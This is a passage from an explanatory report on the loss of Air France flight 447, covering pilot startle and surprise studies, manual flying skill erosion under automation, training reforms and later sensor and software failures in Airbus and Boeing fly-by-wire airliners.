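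Psychologists distinguish startle, a rapid physical and emotional reaction to something intense or threatening, from surprise, a mismatch between events and expectations. Surprised pilots have to replace their understanding of the situation before they can act sensibly, and stress makes that harder.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, directly tested how surprise affects recovery from a stall. Twenty airline pilots, eight of whom had flown mainly the A330, practised recoveries in a moving simulator and then faced the same stall twice. A sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator trimmed the nose up without the pilots' knowledge. Before one run, the researchers told the pilots to expect a stall. Before the other, they led the pilots to expect an exercise on sensory illusions,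 then asked them to look away and rate their motion sickness just as the stall began. Half the pilots did the surprise run first.

| Recovery step | Pilots who met the criterion, stall expected | Stall by surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Start by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down promptly and sufficiently | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
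| Use nose-down trim | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The largest change was in the most important step in a stall. To meet the criterion for that step, a pilot also had to avoid strong roll or rudder inputs at about the same moment, and the pilot of flight 447 was also preoccupied with roll. Average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though the request to look away probably accounts for part of the increase. Casner and colleagues had earlier found that 18 pilots responded more slowly and less correctly when a stall, wind shear or an engine failure was unexpected, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*.

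But all twenty pilots in the simulator recovered, and they lost on average only 186 feet more altitude when surprised. They had practised stalls shortly beforehand, had working instruments and knew they were safe. The experiment suggests that a clumsy first reaction on flight 447 was normal, but it doesn't show that surprise can keep a pilot pulling back on the stick for minutes.

In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate startle from surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight scenarios alone in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft. As they flew, they heard numbers over a headset and pressed a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Each extra point of startle, which the pilots rated themselves on a five-point scale, was associated with answers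 49 milliseconds slower. Surprise had no significant effect of its own. An engine failure slowed answers by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, even after adjusting for both reactions, so controlling the disturbed aircraft probably took more attention than the startle did.

One scenario was a false stall warning that required no correction, yet the pilots' answers were disrupted for much of the 28 seconds measured. The researchers suggested that the continuous sound was responsible. A pilot trying to control roll while alarms continue has both problems at once. The pilots in the study also knew they were in no danger, so they were probably less startled than they would be in a real emergency.

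Practice may reduce the effect of surprise. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and van Paassen, 2018) compared varied and unpredictable exercises with predictable ones. According to Montague, who described the work for Delft University of Technology, the unpredictable training was more effective.

### Fear of flying too fast

A pilot who believes the aircraft is going too fast will raise the nose and cut power. The BEA traced pilots' fear of overspeed partly to theory courses, which put the high-speed stall caused by shock waves on a par with the ordinary stall and describe dangers that modern airliners generally no longer have. Pilots also do not practise flying well beyond the speed limit. But drag on a modern wing rises so steeply at high speed that an aircraft is extremely unlikely to reach speeds at which its structure could start to vibrate dangerously.

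The best evidence that the pilot flying believed flight 447 was going too fast comes from late in the flight. After the captain returned, the thrust levers went to idle, and the pilot flying also tried to extend the speed brakes, panels that add drag. Lacagnina reports that the shaking, the noise of the air and the misleading flight director may have suggested an overspeed.

An earlier cue may also have suggested an overspeed. An arrow beside the speed scale shows the speed the aircraft should reach in ten seconds. When the probe on the right cleared, its reading jumped, and BEA calculated that the arrow may have indicated a marked acceleration at about the time the main stall warning began. Yet the pilot flying chose maximum thrust at that moment, which would make no sense if he feared an overspeed. The false speeds had also been too low. The warning screen gave only a maximum speed, which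 could have encouraged him to pull back on the stick in the first seconds to avoid exceeding it, but fear of an overspeed explains the later actions much better than it explains the initial climb.

Another crew did confuse a stall with an overspeed. In December 1974, ice blocked the probes of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 whose crew had not switched on the probe heating. The displayed speed rose so high that the overspeed warning sounded. When the control column shook to warn of a stall, the pilots mistook the shaking for high-speed buffeting and tried to slow down, and the aircraft stalled. Their displays supported the mistake, unlike those on flight 447.

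### Following the flight director

The pilot flying may have tried to follow the flight director bars, but they cannot have prompted the climb. He was already pulling the nose up towards 11 degrees while the bars were missing, from 2:10:08 to 2:10:17.

The flight director's commands match his actions in the next half-minute better. Between 2:10:26 and 2:10:36, just as his colleague was telling him to descend, the flight director was set to maintain a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. Lacagnina reports that investigators thought this might be why he pushed the nose down too little. The bars were visible again during almost all of the main stall warning, when the flight director was set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Once the aircraft could no longer climb at that rate, following the bars meant raising the nose. However, no recording shows where he was looking, and for the earlier period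 investigators could calculate only the upper limit of the pitch bar's position.

After 2:11:40 the bars were almost always absent, but he still held the stick back. They returned for a few seconds shortly before 2:13 and again about a minute later, and he pulled back on the stick around both times. The stall warning also returned then, because the warning and the bars both depend on valid speed readings, so we cannot tell from the recordings whether he was responding to the bars, the warning or neither.

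### Disbelief of the stall warning

People under heavy workload can miss an alarm, especially if it is rare, harsh or unreliable. When what they see conflicts with what they hear, they tend to favour what they see. BEA cited a laboratory study in which measurements of the body's electrical activity during a piloting task seemed to confirm this for critical alarms. Flying on instruments is mostly visual work, and the crew's displays were confusing.

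The pilots may instead have heard the warning and dismissed it. A pilot who thought the aircraft was still in normal law would have had good reason to dismiss it, because an A330 in normal law cannot stall. This belief could explain why the pilot not flying asked what the first short warnings were. It is a weaker explanation for the response to the main warning, because he had mentioned alternate law more than half a minute earlier, though he may not have understood what the change meant.

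Lacagnina notes that neither copilot mentioned the stall warning or the shaking. But the pilot flying applied maximum thrust as the warning began, which suggests that he heard and believed it but reacted wrongly, with a response suited to low altitude. The later warnings were harder to interpret because they stopped deep in the stall and returned when he pushed the nose down.

### Sidesticks that move independently

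When one pilot of an Airbus pulls the sidestick, the other pilot's stick does not move. Older airliners, and Boeing's fly-by-wire types, have linked control columns, so each pilot can see and feel what the other is doing. The BEA acknowledged that a pilot cannot easily see the other's sidestick inputs, and that the aircraft's pitch is also harder to monitor at night in cloud.

The independent sticks could well have delayed the pilot not flying, who took about 22 seconds to tell his colleague to descend. From then on he knew about the climb, regardless of how much he could see of the other stick. After the main warning began, linked columns might have helped him, and later the captain, notice that someone was still pulling back. They might also have made it obvious that the two pilots were silently competing for control at 2:11:37. The independent sticks cannot explain why the pilot flying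 pulled back in the first place.

Linked columns have not prevented similar accidents. The Northwest 727 had them. So did a Birgenair Boeing 757 that crashed in February 1996 after something, probably insects, blocked a Pitot probe, and a Colgan Air Q400 that stalled in February 2009. The inquiry into the 757 crash blamed the crew's failure to recognise the shaking column as a warning of an imminent stall. The Q400's captain responded to the same warning with the wrong inputs.

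### Whether another crew would have done the same

The BEA set up a human factors group of pilots, a doctor, a specialist in cognitive science and its own investigators. The group asked whether a different crew in the same cockpit would have responded the same way. The answer matters because changing one airline's training will not help much if most pilots would make the same mistake.

The group also listed what designers must provide before relying on pilots to rescue a flight. Signs of trouble must be noticeable and credible, and must quickly point to the right procedure. Pilots must have rehearsed the first actions until they can perform them without fully understanding the fault, and nothing on the displays should suggest a different action. On flight 447, the autopilot alarm was far more noticeable than the false speed readings, no message identified the problem, and the flight director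 at times indicated a climb.

Much of the crew's behaviour was similar to that of crews in earlier incidents. The investigators thought any crew would naturally be surprised when the autopilot disconnected. None of the thirteen earlier crews had visibly applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and almost all of those who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. BEA attributed this reaction to crews not knowing what triggers the warning or how little margin there is before it sounds at cruising altitude. If the pilots of flight 447 also disbelieved the warning, they were not unusual among A330 and A340 crews.

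The sustained pull on Flight 447 was unusual. The closest case involved a TAM A330 on which ice disabled at least two probes at 36,000 feet in November 2003. Investigators treated it separately from the thirteen because they had no crew report. Both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one as far as the stick would go. The nose rose by 8 degrees, and the angle of attack reached 10 degrees during the four-minute event. But the crew pushed the nose down hard each time the stall warning sounded, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

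The pilots of flight 447 were thus not the only ones to react violently at first, and the TAM pilots survived because they pushed when the warning sounded. There are too few cases to tell how many other crews would have kept pulling. Even if one crew in ten would lose control in such an event, there would be about a 25% chance of thirteen crews in a row coming through safely.

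## Whether manual flying skills had eroded

Many people blamed the loss of flight 447 on automation, which they said had made airline pilots forget how to fly. The copilots may once have been able to hand-fly an airliner at cruising height and lost the ability through disuse, or they may never have learned. They may also have had the skill but failed because they did not understand what was happening. The remedies differ, since regular practice restores a lost skill but does little for a pilot who misreads the displays. The word "deskilling" covers both losing a skill and never acquiring it, so using it leaves unclear which happened to the copilots, if either did.

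Nobody had measured these pilots' manual flying in a way that could show whether their skills had eroded. Inspectors flew with Air France crews, but their checks had led to no formal notifications to the airline by the time of the accident. The BEA remarked that crews know what inspectors expect and generally manage to show it. Air France also analysed its flight recordings, but a 1974 agreement with the professional bodies barred it from using them to monitor individual crew members. The best remaining evidence is what the pilots had flown and what their instructors had taught them.

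### The crew's records

| | Captain | Pilot not flying | Pilot flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total flying hours | 10,988 | 6,547 | 2,936 |
| Hours on type | 1,747 | 4,479 | 807 |
| Hours in the last six months | 346 | 204 | 368 |
| Take-offs and landings in the last six months | 33 | 20 | 34 |
| Conventionally controlled airliners | Several, including the Caravelle, A300 and Boeing 737-200 | None listed | None listed |
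| Unreliable-airspeed exercise on the A330 simulator | March 2008 | December 2008 | February 2009 |

The pilot flying gained his private licence in 2000 and his professional and glider licences in 2001. Air France selected him and sent him to a flying school from October 2003, and he qualified on the A320 in 2004. He moved to the long-haul A340 in February 2008 and added the A330 that December.

His colleague had held a professional licence since 1993, but Air France had stopped training new pilots during an economic crisis. He trained as an air traffic control engineer and started on the A320 in 1998. From May 2008 he also worked in the airline's operations centre. Before this trip he had last landed an A330 on 9 March, and he flew the outward leg to Rio to keep his ratings up to date.

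Long-haul pilots log many hours but few take-offs and landings, which is when they normally fly by hand. If each pilot hand-flew for five minutes around each take-off and landing, the pilot flying would have hand-flown for 170 minutes in six months, less than 1% of his 368 flight hours, and his colleague for 100 minutes. None of that time would have been in cruise. The BEA described manual flying at high altitude as non-existent.

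### An exercise for a different emergency

All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed, and the pilot flying had done so only four months before the accident. Air France had added the exercise to its 2008–2009 training programme after water got into the probes of some A320s, but the exercise differed from flight 447 in almost every respect that affected the crew.

| | Simulator exercise | Flight 447 |
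|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight | Climb shortly after take-off | Cruise at 35,000 feet |
| Control law | Normal law | Alternate 2B |
| Speed readings | All three wrong in a similar way | Wrong at different times |
| Alarms | None | Autopilot alarm, stall warning and a changing list of messages |
| Crew's expectation | They knew the scenario | Surprise |

Pilots in the exercise had to notice that the displayed speed did not fit the pitch and engine power. They then set known pitch and power values for climb, level flight, descent and approach, always below 10,000 feet. Air France pilots told investigators that the exercise surprised them little or not at all and that they expected to apply the procedure.

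Air France and Airbus had a sensible reason for choosing this scenario, since no airline can rehearse a failure in every phase of flight and a wrong speed is most dangerous near the ground. Airbus's course also introduced its faults just after take-off, at 900 and 1,800 feet. But the exercise did not teach pilots to recognise the problem from a burst of alarms, or to make small corrections in thin air with unfamiliar roll control.

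Low-altitude training may even have misled the pilot flying. Air France's stall warning procedure for take-off included a pitch of 12.5 degrees. The BEA suggested that he might have remembered this figure and held on to it, forgetting that it applied to another phase of flight. He never mentioned the figure, so this is a guess.

### What the pilots had learned about stalls

Both copilots had practised stalls in light aircraft during basic training. After that, they encountered the stall warning only in one or two simulator sessions on the A320, at about 10,000 feet. The instructor demonstrated the warning, and the trainee expected it and had prepared the response. At that height a pilot sees the speed fall well below its usual value before the warning sounds, so the exercise doesn't show how small the margin between normal speed and the warning is in cruise.

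Neither the conversion courses for the A330 and A340 nor Air France's recurrent training covered the subject again. Airbus and Air France had classified the stall procedure as supplementary, which kept it out of the regular sessions. Airbus's training manual described training in recovery from unusual attitudes as unnecessary because the aircraft had protections. Simulators could not have filled the whole gap, because their data ended at the edge of the flight envelope. They therefore did not behave like the aircraft in a fully developed stall or reproduce its heavy shaking.

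The captain had received more relevant training. His course on the conventionally controlled A300, which he joined in 1990, listed a stall exercise at 33,000 feet, and his A320 course in 1997 included unreliable airspeed and a study of flight at 35,000 feet. But he returned to the cockpit only after the aircraft had stalled, so his failure to identify the stall is weak evidence about whether that training would have helped at the start.

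### What the records support

The BEA found that neither copilot had flown the unreliable-airspeed procedure or practised manual handling at high altitude. It attributed their weaknesses to a probable lack of specific training, but noted that their training had met the regulations. Air France, in a statement reported by AVweb, said there was "no reason to question the crew's technical skills". The two positions can be reconciled, because a crew can meet a standard that leaves out a skill it will need.

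It is harder to establish that the copilots' manual flying skills had eroded. If they had never learned to hand-fly an A330 at cruising height, they had no such skill to lose. They could have lost more basic habits, such as moving the controls gently or lowering the nose at the first sign of a stall. The pilot flying had learned these about eight years earlier, but no record shows how well he once performed them, so there is nothing to compare with his performance on the night of the accident.

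The best evidence of a wider decline is an Air France commission's review of events between 1985 and 2006. The commission reported that piloting abilities were sometimes weak among long-haul pilots and pilots trained from scratch for the airlines, and it noted a loss of general aeronautical knowledge. The long-haul pilots may have been out of practice, but weak handling among recently trained pilots suggests that they never had enough practice. The commission's summary does not distinguish between these explanations. Neither does the BEA, which wrote that training limited pilots' ability to acquire or maintain basic airmanship.

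The failure to diagnose the situation clearly mattered too, since the copilots noticed the loss of airspeed readings but never called for the procedure. However, some of the errors were in handling, and they began before anyone could have worked out the cause. The stick inputs alone raised the load factor to 1.4, and the roll inputs were large enough to keep the aircraft rocking. A pilot can keep the wings level and the nose near its cruising position without knowing why the airspeed readings have failed.

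Poor handling also made diagnosis harder. The safety case, the argument that an aircraft could safely lose all three airspeed readings, assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft, then identify the problem and find the right procedure. On flight 447, according to the BEA, the crew's failure to control the flight path left them unable to understand the situation, so they never reached the procedure. Diagnosis, which had looked like a separate defence, therefore also depended on the first few seconds of hand-flying.

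### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983, five years before the A320 entered service. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, but her reasoning also applies to cockpits. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable. They then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

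People keep a skill by using it, and automation removes the easy practice. An operator who once controlled a process well may perform like a beginner after a long period of watching a machine do it. Yet people usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation.

Operators also understand a process less well when they stop controlling it by hand. Someone at the controls knows the current state of the process and has some idea of what it will do next, while someone who has only been watching must work this out after the alarm, as the process keeps moving. People are also poor at watching, because their attention fades when almost nothing happens. When a computer makes decisions faster or from more data than a person can handle, the person cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

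Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. Airlines had invested little in stall training. The BEA thought that a pilot would encounter an approach to a stall no more than a few times in a career after initial training, but the industry's safety assumptions still required pilots to recognise one and react within seconds.

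Her argument explains why skill should decline, but not how fast or which abilities go first. It also holds even if no one forgets anything, because people who join after the task is automated may never get the practice.

### Measuring what pilots retain

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer studied forgetting in pilots in 1971, well before the A320. Their pilots trained to proficiency in instrument flying, then stopped flying for four months. They largely kept the hand-eye skills of scanning instruments and moving the controls, but became much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. Airline pilots, by contrast, keep flying, but automation does most of the flying for them.

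In *The Relationship Between Manual Handling Performance and Recent Flying Experience in Air Transport Pilots*, Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) examined whether recent flying affected how airline pilots handled an aircraft. They measured deviations from the flight path and the pattern of control movements, which can reveal differences that don't show up in the path. Pilots' very recent flying was related to how they moved the controls. The effect looked like rustiness, and few errors were large enough to matter in operation.

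In the most detailed test, described in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) at NASA put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and removed the automation in stages. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours. All said they had received considerable training in flying without an autopilot or flight director, but only two still practised it even sometimes.

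The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. During arrivals, a deviation of more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude counted as an error.

| Error during arrival | Autopilot on | Hand-flown with flight director | Hand-flown without flight director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Wrong speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
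| Wrong height | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

The differences between the three conditions were not statistically significant, although a study of 16 pilots could easily miss a moderate effect. The pilots had more trouble when the flying was busier, missing 14 of 64 speed assignments when they abandoned a landing and climbed away by hand.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route and shows it on a map. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb-away without a significant error. Three descended below the published minimum height, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the approach. Nearly all could still operate the older radio equipment, so the difficulty was in building and updating a mental picture of where they were and what came next, which Casner described to Inside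 Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

One of the tests resembled flight 447. The researchers blocked the whole pressure system, so that every airspeed display gave the same false reading, and disabled the messages that would have identified the fault. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 diagnosed the problem, but 15 also followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Eight pilots had no more than two warnings each, and the other eight had between four and thirteen.

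These results count against the idea that experienced pilots simply forget how to respond to a stall, since nearly all of them made the right first movement. They also show that recognizing a false airspeed reading may not be enough to keep a pilot away from a stall. But the comparison with flight 447 is rough, because the 747 warns of a stall by shaking the control column, which is hard to miss, and these pilots had about six times the total flying hours of the pilot flying on flight 447.

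Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and had more stall warnings in the airspeed test (the correlation for stall warnings was 0.76). The researchers suggested that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their mental skills sharper. That fits Bainbridge's argument, but pilots who concentrate well may perform better for other reasons. The team had no earlier scores for these pilots, so it had to infer how well they had retained their skills from their accounts of their training.

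Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found clearer evidence of erosion. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, without the flight director, and measured how far each strayed from the radio beam that marks the correct path. The sample included captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and fleet type predicted accuracy better than any other factor. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flying school.

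The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, while a continuous measure of accuracy can detect a small decline long before it causes such an error. The NASA sample also had no short-haul pilots for comparison. Together, the studies suggest that well-learned hand-flying becomes less precise without practice but seldom fails altogether, and that navigation and fault-finding deteriorate more easily.

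This makes it likely that all three pilots of flight 447 were somewhat rusty. Rustiness does not explain why the pilot flying pulled back on the stick for so long, since he had made more take-offs and landings in the previous six months than his colleague. Neither study tested hand-flying in cruise after a loss of protections.

### Why the effect can take a generation to appear

Even if automation stops new pilots from acquiring a skill, an airline may see no effect for many years. The first pilots of its automated aircraft learned on older types and keep much of their hand-flying ability, so the new system looks safer than it will be once they retire. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack.

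A simple model shows the size of the delay. Suppose that careers last 30 years, that retirements are spread evenly and that every new pilot learns only on automated airliners. After t years, a share t/30 of pilots will belong to the new generation. If an airline pairs pilots at random, the share of two-person crews with no older pilot is

(t/30)²

After 10 years, a third of pilots are new, but only 11% of crews have no one from the older generation. After 20 years, the figures are 67% and 44%. Real airlines delay the change further by pairing a senior captain with a junior copilot, so crews made up entirely of new pilots become common only when those pilots start to become captains.

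Long-haul flights can be an exception, because two copilots may be left at the controls while the captain rests. On flight 447, the captain was the only pilot whose record listed conventionally controlled airliners, and he was in the rest compartment. Both copilots had started their airline careers on the A320. The accident happened 21 years after that aircraft entered service, as the generation argument would predict.

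One accident cannot prove the argument, however. The Northwest crew who mistook a stall for an overspeed did so in 1974, when pilots flew by hand far more. The skill studies are also inconclusive, because they mostly tested people who had first learned to fly by hand. Casner and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold if future training put less emphasis on basic handling.

### Training reforms

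From the summer of 2009, Air France gave its A320, A330 and A340 pilots an extra simulator session covering unreliable airspeed in cruise as well as at take-off, high-altitude flight in alternate law, the approach to a stall, and landing without airspeed indications. In September 2009, Airbus recommended that all operators add high-altitude hand-flying and the unreliable-airspeed procedure to their next recurrent training, in both normal and alternate law.

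The BEA asked EASA, the European aviation regulator, to make high-altitude stall exercises compulsory. It also asked for training in all the control laws, more realistic simulators and scenarios that surprise the crew. Manufacturers and regulators meanwhile rewrote the stall procedure. Before the accident, pilots learned to reduce the angle of attack and apply full thrust together, while losing as little height as possible. Under the new procedure, they learn to reduce the angle of attack first, even if the aircraft loses height.

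Regulators then turned much of this into rules on upset recovery training, which teaches pilots to prevent and recover from dangerous pitch, bank or speed. A 2013 rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave airlines until March 2019 to train pilots in full stalls, recovery from upsets and hand-flying with unreliable airspeed. European airlines had to add upset training from May 2016. Since December 2019, student airline pilots in Europe have had to complete at least three hours of it in a real aircraft.

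Regulators have mostly left everyday hand-flying to the airlines' judgement. In 2013 both the FAA and EASA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. In 2016, however, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew manually. The FAA issued fuller guidance in 2022. The reforms therefore address skills that pilots had never been taught more directly than skills they might lose through disuse.

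Evidence that the new training works is mixed. In simulator experiments by Landman and colleagues, surprise still impaired pilots' first reactions to a stall despite recent practice, though unpredictable exercises worked better than predictable ones. The usual practice may help less. In the NASA study, pilots who said they had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training did no better on any of the three instrument failures than those who had not.

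Accident figures cannot yet settle the matter. AirAsia flight 8501 stalled in December 2014, before most of the new rules took effect, and such accidents are too rare to show a change quickly. Airbus's latest fatal accident rate for fly-by-wire airliners is 0.04 per million flights. If a quarter of those accidents were losses of control, there would be one loss-of-control accident in every 100 million flights. Training that halved the risk would then prevent only one or two accidents over as many flights as these aircraft have made since 1988.

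A more direct test would give the same pilots an unannounced loss of airspeed in cruise before the new training and again a year or more later. The test would be hard to keep a surprise, because Airbus and Air France told the BEA that pilots soon learn which scenarios to expect in the simulator.

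## Other failures found late in fly-by-wire fleets

Between 2005 and 2025, at least six other Boeing and Airbus fly-by-wire airliners failed in unfamiliar ways, after airlines had been flying their types for 10 to 37 years. Two of these failures ended in fatal stalls. Four began with false data from a sensor or from the unit that processes sensor readings, as flight 447 did, although none involved ice in the speed probes.

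### An accelerometer that had failed four years earlier

On 1 August 2005, ten years after the Boeing 777 entered service, a 777 operating as Malaysia Airlines flight 124 was climbing out of Perth towards Kuala Lumpur. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007) describes a low-airspeed message near 38,000 feet, followed by a display showing the speed close to both the overspeed and stall limits. The aircraft pitched up and climbed to about 41,000 feet while its speed fell from 270 knots to 158, and the stall warning went off. The crew disconnected the autopilot, steadied the aircraft and landed safely back at Perth.

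The false data came from the air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), which supplies speed, altitude, attitude and acceleration to the other computers. The 777's unit has more accelerometers than it needs, so it can keep working after one fails. One had failed in June 2001, and the software had excluded it. When a second failed during this flight, the software began using the first again and passed that accelerometer's false readings to the autopilot and the primary flight computer.

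Johnson and Holloway, who studied the case at the University of Glasgow and NASA, wrote that the anomaly had existed since the original software and that testing had missed it. According to a post on a pilots' forum, *ADIRU failure once again?*, three earlier versions of the software contained the same error, which stayed hidden because other features suppressed its effect. A forum post is weak evidence, but the regulator's response fits it. The trade publication FlightGlobal reported that the FAA told 777 operators to reinstall older software, which would have made little sense if the older versions had been just as dangerous.

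The spare accelerometers also helped hide the error. The first failure did not affect how the aircraft flew for four years, so nobody had a reason to ask what the software would do after a second failure.

### Qantas 72 and two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, 14 years after the A330 entered service, a Qantas A330 pitched down without a command. It was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) began sending brief false values, or spikes, for all its flight data. Two minutes later the flight control computers pushed the nose down, and they did so again less than three minutes after that. The captain pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine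 of the 12 crew members were injured.

The spikes that mattered were in angle of attack, because in normal law the computers lower the nose when that angle becomes too large. Airbus had foreseen that a unit might send a false value, and the computers used an algorithm to filter such values out:

1. The computers compared the three angles of attack with their median, and used the average of the first two for the control law.
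2. If one of those two values strayed too far from the median, the computers stopped updating the average and held the last good one for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the bad value lasted for more than a second, the computers rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
4. If it did not last, the computers went back to the current average when the 1.2 seconds were over.

The algorithm could handle a single short spike, because the held value covered it, and a lasting fault, because the computers rejected the unit before the holding period ended. It could not handle a second short spike at the exact moment when the 1.2-second holding period ended. Neither spike lasted long enough for the computers to reject the unit, and they then accepted the current values without holding the average again.

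The effect is easy to follow in numbers. The false angle was about 50.6 degrees. Suppose that the true angle was 2 degrees.

| Time after first spike | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Angle used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° |
| 0 seconds | 50.6° | 2° | 2° | 2° (held) |
| 0.6 seconds | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2° | 2° | about 26° (average of units 1 and 2) |

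At an angle of attack of 26 degrees, an A330 would be deep in a stall. The stall protection and a separate correction against pitching up at high speed both responded to the false angle. The ATSB found that together they moved the elevators, which control pitch, 10 degrees nose-down.

If the computers had used the median of all three values, as they do for airspeed, the spike would have had no effect. But averaging the first two sensors cancels much of the error when the aircraft flies slightly sideways, because they are on opposite sides of the nose. On flight 447, two or more sources were wrong at the same time, so any correct source was outvoted, whereas on Qantas 72 a false value reached the controls even though two of the three sources were right throughout.

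The ATSB thought that the faulty unit had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another, for example by sending an altitude labelled as an angle of attack. It knew of only three such failures in over 128 million hours of unit operation. One of them happened on another Qantas A330 in the same area that December. Investigators never found the trigger, and they considered interference from a nearby naval radio station, which had been suspected, unlikely. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes their finding that, in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, QF72 was the only flight on which this weakness in the algorithm had led to a pitch-down command. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm.

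### Two sensors frozen at almost the same angle

Qantas 72 involved false data from one unit. In two other cases, ice jammed two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an A320-family aircraft. These sensors are small vanes that turn with the airflow. Because the two jammed vanes gave matching readings, the computers treated the working one as faulty.

The first case was XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an A320 that crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan on 27 November 2008, 20 years after the type entered service. Two XL pilots were running checks on the aircraft before the airline returned it at the end of a lease. Three days earlier, maintenance staff had rinsed the aircraft with water without covering the sensors. According to BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010), water got into at least two of them and froze at cruising altitude.

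One of the planned checks was to slow down until the stall protection acted. The crew improvised it at about 3,000 feet, far lower than they should have, and waited for the computers to stop the angle of attack from rising. The computers were still using the angle from the cruise, so they did not intervene. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, and the captain applied full power. By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal tail fully nose-up as the aircraft slowed. The computers then switched to direct law, in which pilots must trim by hand, but neither pilot did. The extra thrust drove the nose up further, the aircraft stalled and all seven people aboard died.

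The Flight Safety Foundation lists the crew's lack of training and experience in such check flights among the factors in the crash. But the crew also relied on the protection they were testing, and flew too low to recover if it failed. Airbus's accident statistics exclude the crash because it was not a revenue flight.

The second case had the opposite effect. On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 with 109 people aboard, was climbing from Bilbao towards 31,000 feet. The A321 had entered service 20 years earlier. One sensor had stuck at 4.2 degrees and a second at 4.6, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. Those angles are normal early in a climb, but the stall protection acts at a lower angle as the Mach number rises. As the aircraft climbed and accelerated, that limit fell below the stuck readings, and the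 computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall.

The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators, describes what followed. The copilot noticed something odd on the speed scale and disengaged the autopilot, and the aircraft began to descend. The crew took about a minute to stop the descent, by which time the aircraft had lost 4,000 feet. The thread *OEB Alpha Prot* on a pilots' forum reproduces the warning that crews received about this failure. In the worst case, pulling the stick fully back would not stop the nose from dropping. The aircraft would also gain speed as it dived, which would lower the limit further.

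The Lufthansa pilots levelled off but had to keep pulling on the stick. They exchanged messages with maintenance staff on the ground, who could see the aircraft's data. According to AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014*, the crew first switched off the third air data unit, which had no effect, and switched it back on. Maintenance then worked out that the first two sensors had frozen, and suggested switching off the second unit. That left one frozen value and one good value, which disagreed, so the flight controls went to alternate law and the nose-down command ended. The crew flew on to Munich.

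The two cases are evidence against an easy remedy for flight 447, which would be to keep stall protection working from the angle-of-attack sensors when the airspeed readings fail. Ice can also jam several of those sensors at once, and the protection can then miss a real stall or act when there is none. The switch to alternate law solved the problem for the Lufthansa crew.

### A circuit breaker reset in flight

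AirAsia flight 8501 most closely resembles flight 447. The A320 crashed on 28 December 2014 while flying from Surabaya to Singapore, killing all 162 people aboard. The type had been in service for 26 years.

The AirAsia accident began with a cracked solder joint in the electronics of the rudder travel limiter, which restricts how far the rudder can move at high speed, according to DW's *AirAsia final report blames crew, computer fault* (2015). The fault had appeared 23 times in the preceding year. The Indonesian investigators' report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015), notes that it had been returning at shorter intervals despite repeated maintenance, and that three days before the accident the captain had watched an engineer clear it on the ground by resetting a circuit breaker.

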